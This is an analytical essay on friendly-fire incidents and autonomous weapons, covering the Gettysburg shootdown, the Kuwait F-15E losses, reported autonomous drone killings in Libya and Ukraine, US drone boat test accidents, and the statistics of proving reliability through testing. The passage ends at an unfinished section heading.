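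The Gettysburg ran air defence for the warships sailing with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen backed by Iran, had been attacking US Navy ships with missiles and drones. The cruiser's job was to shoot these down with Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation report with names and many conclusions blacked out.

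### The night of 21 December

At about 5 p.m. GMT the carrier group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them, and sailors on its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it, Air Force Times reports.

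The jets began returning while a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre, where sailors follow the radar picture. The ship's helicopter was also landing, so the crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage. An E-2D Hawkeye, the aircraft that monitors the sky for the whole group, had a faulty radar. The Gettysburg's sailors thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and when two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", they mistook them for cruise missiles.

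The first jet, serving as a tanker, had just refuelled the second. At about 11.25 p.m. the tanker's crew saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a Houthi drone, until it turned towards them. Both men ejected before it hit, and both survived. The pilot of the second jet used the afterburners to try to outrun another missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, close enough to shake the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

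At 11.25 a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed that one of the supposed missiles had the blue marking of a friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was following the fight on the admiral's behalf, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch. The investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. For the rest of the five minutes, the third jet's safety depended on the same crew that had just misidentified the other two.

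### What broke and what people missed

The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who described out-of-date IFF information, encrypted replies that did not appear on the screen, and "spiral tracks". Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable, and it was down that evening from about six until just after nine. It came back more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone cannot explain why the jets appeared as unknown. But the investigators also found a problem with the Link 16 messages in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity.

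Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and needed a software fix. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none of this. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which means that sailors who had doubts did not press them hard enough. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists several.

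There were human failures too. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group. The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise but cut it to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships. Sailors did not properly report the equipment faults up the chain of command, and the new watch did not know that IFF was down. The investigators wrote of a "false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

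This belief probably did more damage than either fault. A sailor who thinks IFF is working will reasonably treat an aircraft's failure to reply as a sign of an enemy, even though silence means nothing when the system is broken. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew had "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had much less information.

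The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", though they accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had also failed to judge how much risk had built up in the group. Captain Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times describes this as a removal, but The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour.

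### The automatic check that should have stopped the shot

Aegis already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, according to Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives the correct encrypted reply. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unofficial information, so his account of the night is less certain than his description of the system.

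In that account, one operator did get a correct reply from the jet. The crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

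Eyer blames the ship's command software, which sometimes delayed IFF replies, radar-emission reports and position messages from Link 16. Nobody had told the crew about these faults. If he is right, the Gettysburg's three apparently separate ways of recognising a friendly jet all depended on the same program. A warhead whose two safety locks share one damp circuit has the same weakness. The crew could have identified the jet independently through another network for sharing radar data, but that network was down.

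The official findings support Eyer on the IFF software and on the problem with position messages. They also make it hard to blame the shootdown on human error alone. A person chose to fire, but did so because faulty software had failed to show some information.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which most readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles.

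By the next day, people familiar with the case suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the case was "perplexing". A pilot defending an area should first send an IFF query and then, without a friendly reply, fly close enough to look. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, but a missing reply would not have justified an attack. Unverified footage seems to show the Kuwaiti jet attacking at least one F-15E from within visual range. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) points out that, if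 the footage is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot could probably have recognised the aircraft.

Kuwaiti forces had good reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. That week a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft on their way to bomb an air base, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

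Central Command promised more information after its investigation but had apparently not published final findings by early December. Abraham's *Iran war*, an overview in Gulf News on 7 December, still calls the shootdown "apparent" friendly fire. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats it as a warning about AI, but it is a poor example if a pilot fired the missiles.

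Both cases weaken the argument that a person who approves each attack will usually not repeat a mistake, because people stop only if they realise they have made one. The Gettysburg fired twice in about a minute, and the Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired three times. Still, the Gettysburg did not fire on the third jet, and a fleet of autonomous weapons with a shared flaw could attack far more than three targets.

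### How often people attack the wrong target

Nobody has a reliable overall rate for human mistakes of this kind. Abraham lists friendly-fire cases from 1991 to 2026, including two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994 and an Iranian warship that hit another Iranian vessel during an exercise in 2020, killing 19 sailors. The list shows that such mistakes keep happening in different armed forces, but not how often, because it leaves out the attacks that went right.

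The best-known figure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or nearly a quarter. This share isn't an error rate, because it also depends on how many Americans the enemy killed. If the Iraqi army had killed ten times as many Americans, friendly fire would have caused only about 3 per cent of the deaths, with the same number of mistakes.

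The number of accidents per day is not a very useful measure when accidents are rare and come in clusters. By 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the Iran war, about 200 American fighters had taken part and friendly fire had destroyed three of them. At that rate the United States would have lost about 200 jets to friendly fire by December. It actually lost at least four. The fourth was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

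Data on civilian harm are worse because the counts come from different sources. The American-led coalition against Islamic State carried out about 35,000 air strikes and acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians, or one for every 25 strikes. Airwars, a monitoring group that collects local reports, put the number at 8,000 or more, or about one for every four strikes. Both counts include civilians whom commanders expected to die when they approved a strike, so they do not measure mistakes alone.

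The Gettysburg's record is hard to compare with that of the Patriot batteries in 2003. Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. The Navy had shot down one of its own jets, and the Houthis had tried to attack its ships more than 200 times. The Navy's record looks far better, but the 200 are Houthi attacks, not American shots, and the number of friendly flights within range of the ships is unknown. People were also watching the screens in both cases, so we could learn little about human judgment from the comparison.

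Another problem with comparing the error rates of people and autonomous weapons is that people give machines the easier work. An automatic gun on a warship mostly fires at fast objects over open sea, while soldiers have to decide whether a man on a crowded street is a fighter. The gun could easily have a lower error rate than the soldiers and still be a terrible choice for their task.

Near misses often go uncounted as well. Central Command's first statement on the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that went down, and the Navy published its official account of the near miss a year later. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake, but the missiles did not reach it because of a radar malfunction, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online. A count of destroyed aircraft would not include that error.

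The fairest way to compare crews with software would be to give both the same recorded radar data, including the same broken IFF, and count how many friendly aircraft each attacked and how many real missiles each let through. The test still would not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real battle.

### Whether more automation would have helped

If Aegis had been firing automatically on 21 December with the same wrong labels, it would probably have attacked the same two jets, and perhaps the third, since nobody would have been there to hesitate. Automating the decision to fire would therefore not have made this accident less likely, and might have made it worse.

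Automating more of the checking would probably have prevented the shootdown. A computer that detected it was not receiving IFF replies could have put a warning on every screen, so the new watch would not have depended on the old one to mention the fault. It could also have kept the friendly label on a jet that disappeared from the radar for a few minutes and came back roughly where it should have been. But it might then also give that label to a missile arriving in the same place.

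A stricter rule that blocked every launch while IFF was faulty would have saved the jet, but on a night of real cruise missile attacks it could also have led to the deaths of many sailors. Eyer says the ships had orders to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly, which are hard to follow safely when the identification system often fails.

Better information does not help if the crew misreads it. In 1988 another American Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors told the captain it was descending towards them. Software that checked their reports against the recorded altitude might have prevented the attack.

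In Kuwait, a device that stopped the pilot's missiles from firing after a friendly IFF reply might have saved all three F-15Es, but only if their transponders were on. An autonomous interceptor with good cameras might also have recognised them, or it might have treated every unidentified aircraft that morning as Iranian and fired faster than the pilot did. Nothing published so far indicates which outcome was more likely.

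The case for automation is stronger for a 2001 bombing accident at Kuwait's Udairi training range. A US Navy pilot mistook an observation post for the target and dropped three bombs, killing six people, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. The safe and target areas on a range are fixed, so a fairly simple interlock could compare the aim point with a map and block the release. Building one for a battlefield, where friendly troops move, would be much harder.

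Too little is known about the F-16 lost in December 2026 to judge its loss this way. In its preliminary statement, Central Command did not name the type of aircraft that targeted the F-16 or explain how the mistake happened, and Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

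## Autonomous drone killings in Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

A captain chose to fire over the Red Sea, and a pilot apparently did over Kuwait. In three other cases, in Libya in 2020 and later in Ukraine, drones may have chosen their own targets without human approval. These cases bear directly on whether autonomous weapons hurt people by accident before they do so on purpose, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for the Patriot shootdowns.

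### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In early 2020 Libya's UN-backed government was fighting forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey sent the government frigates, artillery, drones and advisers despite a UN arms embargo. The government went on the offensive on 27 March, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli.

In a few sentences of a 548-page report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and dives into its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

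Many journalists and academics thought this may have been the first killing by an autonomous weapon. Dawes suggested in *An autonomous robot may have already killed people* that historians might see it as the start of the next major arms race.

The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its sentence used the word "or", so it would be true even if remotely piloted drones had made every attack. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph were losses of Russian-made Pantsir anti-aircraft systems, which the panel said occurred even when crews aimed by camera to avoid jamming. The technology site The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's troops.

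It is also unclear whether any Kargu-2 attacked without a person choosing the target. KPBS (2021) reported that an operator can fly the drone by hand or let it steer itself. A weapon programmed to work without a radio link may still have one. Two experts disagreed in a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that "we don't necessarily know", and noted that howitzers and long-range rockets were hitting the same troops.

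The manufacturer, STM, had advertised software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", but after the panel's report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence of what the drone could do, because STM had reason to exaggerate in its advertising and to play down the drone's abilities when the UN was investigating an arms embargo.

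The panel's list of illegal arms transfers contains another candidate for the first autonomous killing, an Israeli Harpy. The list records the Harpy on 6 April 2020 and the Kargu-2 on 27 May, two months into the offensive. Nobody disputes that a Harpy can find and attack a radar by itself. If someone used one against a crewed radar, it may have killed people autonomously before any Kargu-2 did. Journalists were more interested in the Kargu-2 because it uses a camera and can attack people directly. Kallenborn pointed out that a Harpy is unlikely to mistake a child walking down the street for a target, because the child does not carry a powerful radar, but image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier.

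The panel's report is therefore decent evidence that a drone capable of choosing targets reached Libya, and weak evidence that it chose any.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The second case became public in a New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London.

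Kokhanovskyy described a single test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns on the front line. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives the fullest retelling. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for and attacked targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video.

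The date of the test is uncertain. Kokhanovskyy spoke of a test two years earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* both put it in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around the middle of that year. But SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. By mid-2024 the Russians were on the offensive, at Chasiv Yar. Either SOFX is wrong about the counteroffensive or the test took place earlier than most accounts suggest.

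Nobody saw the autonomous drones kill anyone. After the test, operators flew piloted drones over the area, found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible. That is plausible, but shells, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front, and SOFX does not report how the operators ruled these out.

Other writers then made the number sound more definite than it was. "A couple of soldiers" became "two Russian soldiers" in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) and "at least two combatants" in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's essay *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). All of them rely on the same interview. *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, is more careful and repeatedly uses "allegedly".

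Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. Ukraine's rules require a person to verify a target before a drone strikes, and he told New Scientist that he "would love to operate without that restriction". He is also building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only for the last step. But he was admitting to something the current rules forbid, at an event his own embassy had organised. He also did not claim that the drones were a great success or that the army had adopted them. The defence ministry did not comment.

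If he is telling the truth, these killings were deliberate. The people who launched the drones wanted them to kill whoever was in the area, and enemy soldiers at the front are normally lawful targets. Nobody can tell whether the drones also killed someone they should not have, such as a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. If one drone hit each of the two soldiers and a third hit the truck, the other seven missed, failed or hit something nobody recorded. When a test has no video, people can confirm intended deaths fairly easily because they go and look for them, but they can easily miss unintended ones.

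Small Wars Journal points out that drones with no link to an operator may leave no video or operator's log, so an army cannot properly review an attack and can easily deny a bad one.

The test may not have been the first in Ukraine either. According to dev.ua, New Scientist referred to reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help. Those reports distinguished vehicles from infantry, but a military vehicle usually has a driver, who could be killed in such an attack. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, though nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

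### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model that looks like a large toy aeroplane.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the account of the attack in a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Russian operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks was to choose the exact point to hit. On its approach, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

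The evidence set out in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) comes mainly from Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen flying together sent radio signals, so it is very unlikely that anyone was piloting them. Some drones in this war have no antenna because the pilot steers them through a long optical fibre, but Meduza does not mention investigators finding any fibre.

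Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots and cameras and that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling the computers in Russia but said they were easy to buy from resellers. A Jetson does not prove that a drone chooses targets, because the drone could also use it to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

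The data on the computers are better evidence. They were unencrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and the code, which listed the types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only needed to reach a map position would not need that list.

The reporters saw and photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the newspaper showed no remains of the fatal drone. For that drone, readers have to trust Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russia's worst weapons. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a log from the fatal flight. The drone hit the wall before it reached the petrol station, so it may have crashed while still navigating, before its software had picked a tank.

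Even so, this is by far the best documented of the three cases. Investigators had wreckage and readable code, reporters examined some of the hardware, and the manufacturer identified it. Ukraine had found similar drones before the attack, and says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May.

### A deliberate attack with the wrong victims

The operators reportedly chose a particular petrol station and left only the choice of tank to the software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is therefore only partly right that they "selected a target category, not a victim". But nobody aimed at the three people who died, and the drone did not explode where anyone wanted it to.

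The deaths were therefore unintended only in a narrow sense. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up a propane tank in a city and might well have killed more than three people. Whether the station had any military use is unclear. If it had none, the attack was unlawful from the start, even though the drone hit a wall before reaching its target. The people who launched it could also foresee that someone near a petrol station might die, even if they had no particular victim in mind.

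The strike is hard to classify as either an accident or deliberate harm, because it was an accident during an attack that may itself have been deliberate misuse. It was also a malfunction if the designers required the software to avoid buildings, but if the software had no way to detect them, it worked as specified and the fault was in the design or the planned route.

People often describe the case as a machine choosing its victims, but the reported failure was one of navigation. An error of target choice happens when the software picks the wrong thing, for instance by mistaking a row of water heaters for propane tanks. An error of navigation happens when the weapon hits something on the way to a correctly chosen target. Both can kill the same person on the same street, but different measures prevent them:

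| | Error of target choice | Error of navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | The software attacks the wrong object | The drone hits something before it reaches the right object |
| Would a person approving the target help? | Yes, if they can see it clearly and have time | No, because the target was right |
| Would a person flying the drone help? | Yes | Probably, if they can see the obstacle |
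| What else would help? | Better recognition, or a shorter list of permitted targets | Obstacle detection, a higher approach, or a fuze that arms only near the target |

Having an operator only approve the propane tank as a target would not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the flats and turned away, although pilots also crash drones, particularly when jamming cuts the video. Artillery shells that fall short kill people in much the same way, and nobody thinks the shell selected those people as targets.

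The two kinds of error can also be connected. If the software recognised a tank from a distance and steered straight for it, the building may have been in the way. Choosing the target too early would then have caused the navigation error, and autonomy would be more relevant than the crash alone suggests. Only a record of the drone's last seconds could show whether this happened.

Accounts also differ on what killed the victims. Most describe an explosion, but a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, carried in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), attributes the deaths to the remains of the drone after it crashed. A fuze that stayed locked until the drone was close to its target might have prevented the deaths if an explosion caused them, but not if falling wreckage did.

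### Which came first

Several writers called one of these cases a first, but they qualified the claim differently, so all of them could be right. SOFX called the Bakhmut test the first publicly acknowledged case of an autonomous weapon attacking people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

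The timeline below adds the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the South African gun accident of 2007.

| Date | Weapon | Reported deaths | Did anyone mean to kill them? | Evidence that the weapon chose the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Patriot, Iraq | 3 friendly airmen | No | Good for the misidentifications; one launch was probably automatic |
| 2007 | Anti-aircraft gun, South Africa | 9 of the army's own soldiers | No | None; it was in manual mode |
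| 2020 | Kargu-2, Libya | None confirmed | Yes, if there were any | Weak |
| About 2024 | Quadcopters, near Bakhmut | "A couple" of Russian soldiers | Yes | One manufacturer's account |
| July 2026 | Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | 3 civilians | Not these three, as far as anyone knows | Good for the design, weaker for this flight |

Whether autonomous weapons first killed enemies or soldiers on their own side depends mostly on how an autonomous weapon is defined. The ICRC's broad definition can include landmines, which had killed both enemies and the soldiers who laid them long before 2003. Under that definition the question can't be answered, because nobody recorded which happened first.

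Under the American definition, which excludes mines, the earliest death in the timeline that clearly qualifies is that of Nathan White, a US Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in April 2003. This assumes that Hawley is right that the missile launched automatically. The downing of the British Tornado does not clearly qualify, because the Patriot crew decided to fire. If White's death counts, the first unintended death came about two decades before the first intended one, mainly because Patriot was meant to hit missiles with nobody inside.

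The American definition might also exclude the Molniya as semi-autonomous, since a particular petrol station could well count as a target that a person selected. The drone was clearly autonomous if it was programmed to fly on and attack a propane tank elsewhere in the city when it found none at the station. If it would have crashed into the station anyway, the software was only improving the aim.

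Most people who worry about "killer robots" define them more narrowly, as weapons that use AI to recognise targets and attack them without a person's approval. Under that definition, the claim that accidents come first looks wrong, because the deliberate killings near Bakhmut came before the unintended ones in Zaporizhzhia, though the only evidence for this order is one man's account. If only cases with physical evidence count, both Bakhmut and Libya are excluded, and the first known deaths are the unintended ones in Zaporizhzhia.

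If only deliberate misuse counts as deliberate harm, the killing of enemy soldiers near Bakhmut does not qualify. The Zaporizhzhia incident could then be both the first accident and the first misuse, if the petrol station was not a lawful target.

Taking each type of weapon separately does not settle the timing claim either. As far as anyone has reported, Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters killed their intended targets first, while the AI-guided Molniya killed unintended ones first. Both weapons were experimental, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025, so there were few opportunities for either kind of death. Members of the Russian and Ukrainian teams that built and tested these drones may also have been injured even earlier, but neither side has much reason to publish such injuries during a war.

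## US drone boat accidents of 2025 and what testing can prove

American drone testers work under more scrutiny than Russian or Ukrainian ones. In 2025 journalists found out about a series of accidents in American tests, mostly with drone boats the Navy was trying out for Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones quickly. No serious injuries have been reported, although one man narrowly avoided one.

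### A boat that fled from its towboat

On 23 June 2025 a group of drone boats lined up at a marina near the Port Hueneme naval base in California. They were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), fast boats from BlackSea Technologies. The Navy was mainly testing the software that steers them, and L3Harris and Anduril had each supplied a version. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length.

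Crewed boats were supposed to tow the GARCs out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. But one GARC with L3Harris's software switched into autonomous mode while still on its tow rope. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, and the towboat was much closer than that. The GARC sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control of the GARC, fell into the water. The GARC then turned and came towards him at speed, for reasons that are still unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out, ending an incident that had lasted three minutes.

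Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the GARC a message that released the safety lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. A person with direct knowledge of the accident told Reuters that it resulted from both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's systems and the autonomy software.

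The operator's slip explains little, because people often send wrong messages, and one wrong message should not be enough to set a boat moving when it is tied to another boat with a man in it. The software may even have worked as specified, since keeping 80 metres from everything is sensible for a boat alone at sea. In that case, the specification was wrong because it did not allow for a boat tied to another.

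After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made each boat show clearly which mode it was in. Both changes look cheap. Hazard analysis, which means looking for such dangers before anyone uses a system, might have led to them earlier.

The accident fits the argument that new weapons endanger the people around them before they endanger an enemy, but it supports that argument only partly because the boat was unarmed. According to Manson, Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

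### Boats that stopped

A month earlier, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software had shut down during another Navy test, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. According to The Daily Upside's summary, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. Military personnel towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

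The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors complained of safety violations and bad guidance from Anduril in a routine follow-up report. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration, according to Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes the Journal's article.

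Stopping when something goes wrong is a common safety measure that works well for a factory robot, but a boat that stops at sea becomes an obstacle. Sherwood News, citing the *WSJ*, reports that the idle boats were a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. In July, a similar hazard led to a collision.

During that test, also off California, a drone boat from the company Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit it from the side. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat hitting a wave at high speed, rising out of the water and passing over the front of the stalled boat. The BlackSea boat then seemed to continue on its course.

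Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, as in June. Neither the Navy nor the two boatbuilders would comment, so it is still unclear why the moving boat did not avoid the stationary one. Afterwards the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought the technology for the tests, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

In August an Anduril interceptor, a drone that brings down other drones, crashed during a test and started a 22-acre fire. The Daily Upside says the fire was in Oregon, while Sherwood News says it was at an airport in California. Oregon is probably right. Sherwood News may have confused the fire with engine damage to an Anduril uncrewed fighter jet in California the same month. Neither outlet says what caused the crash.

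### "We do fail … a lot"

Anduril answered the press reports in a blog post, calling the failures a "tiny fraction" of the thousands of tests it carries out each year and accusing its competitors of supplying the stories. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the reply, in which Anduril says more than 200 engineers test its products at six sites and compares its failures to the explosions of SpaceX's Starship rocket. It says several drone boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. When a launch tube for its Altius drone recoiled dangerously, the company paused the demonstration, and the drone flew successfully two days later.

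A Semafor journalist thought a company was "doing very well" if test failures were the worst thing its critics could find (Semafor's *Anduril CEO*). That is mostly fair, because engineers test to find faults, and a company could easily report no failures by testing only what it already knew would work.

But the "tiny fraction" is not good evidence that the weapons are safe. Suppose Anduril ran 5,000 tests in a year and ten went wrong, or one in 500. An army that flew 1,000 drones once a day with that failure rate would average two failures a day. The tests would also cover boats, aircraft, interceptors and many versions of their software, so the overall rate would not describe any one of them.

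Anduril also cites the view that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. That depends on how the weapon fails. A drone that drops into an empty field wastes some money, but one that turns back towards its launch crew is much worse than having no drone.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Even a perfect test record proves less than most people expect. Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers can work out how high *p* could be before such a run would have been unlikely. By convention "unlikely" means a chance of 5 per cent, so they solve

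(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Time for the clean trials at ten a day |
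| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 820 years |

A test that gives 95 per cent confidence can still pass an unreliable weapon. A weapon that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If an army tested 20 different weapons with that failure rate, it should expect one of them to pass.

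Rarer faults are much harder to find. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, 300 trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

Showing by testing alone that a fuze meets the American standard of one failure in a million would take three million trials without a failure, which nobody runs. Engineers can instead test its two safety locks separately. If the locks failed independently, 3,000 clean trials of each would be enough, but separate trials cannot show that the locks are independent. To rule out a shared weakness such as the damp circuit, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials of complete fuzes. Most of the confidence about very rare failures therefore has to come from the design, and engineers use the tests to check whether they have understood it.

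Trials of autonomous weapons are often not independent. When the same software causes a dozen boats to shut down together, testers have found only one fault. Similarly, a dozen identical boats completing the same route on the same calm afternoon is better evidence than one boat completing it, but much weaker evidence than twelve separate trials in different conditions.

### What simulation adds

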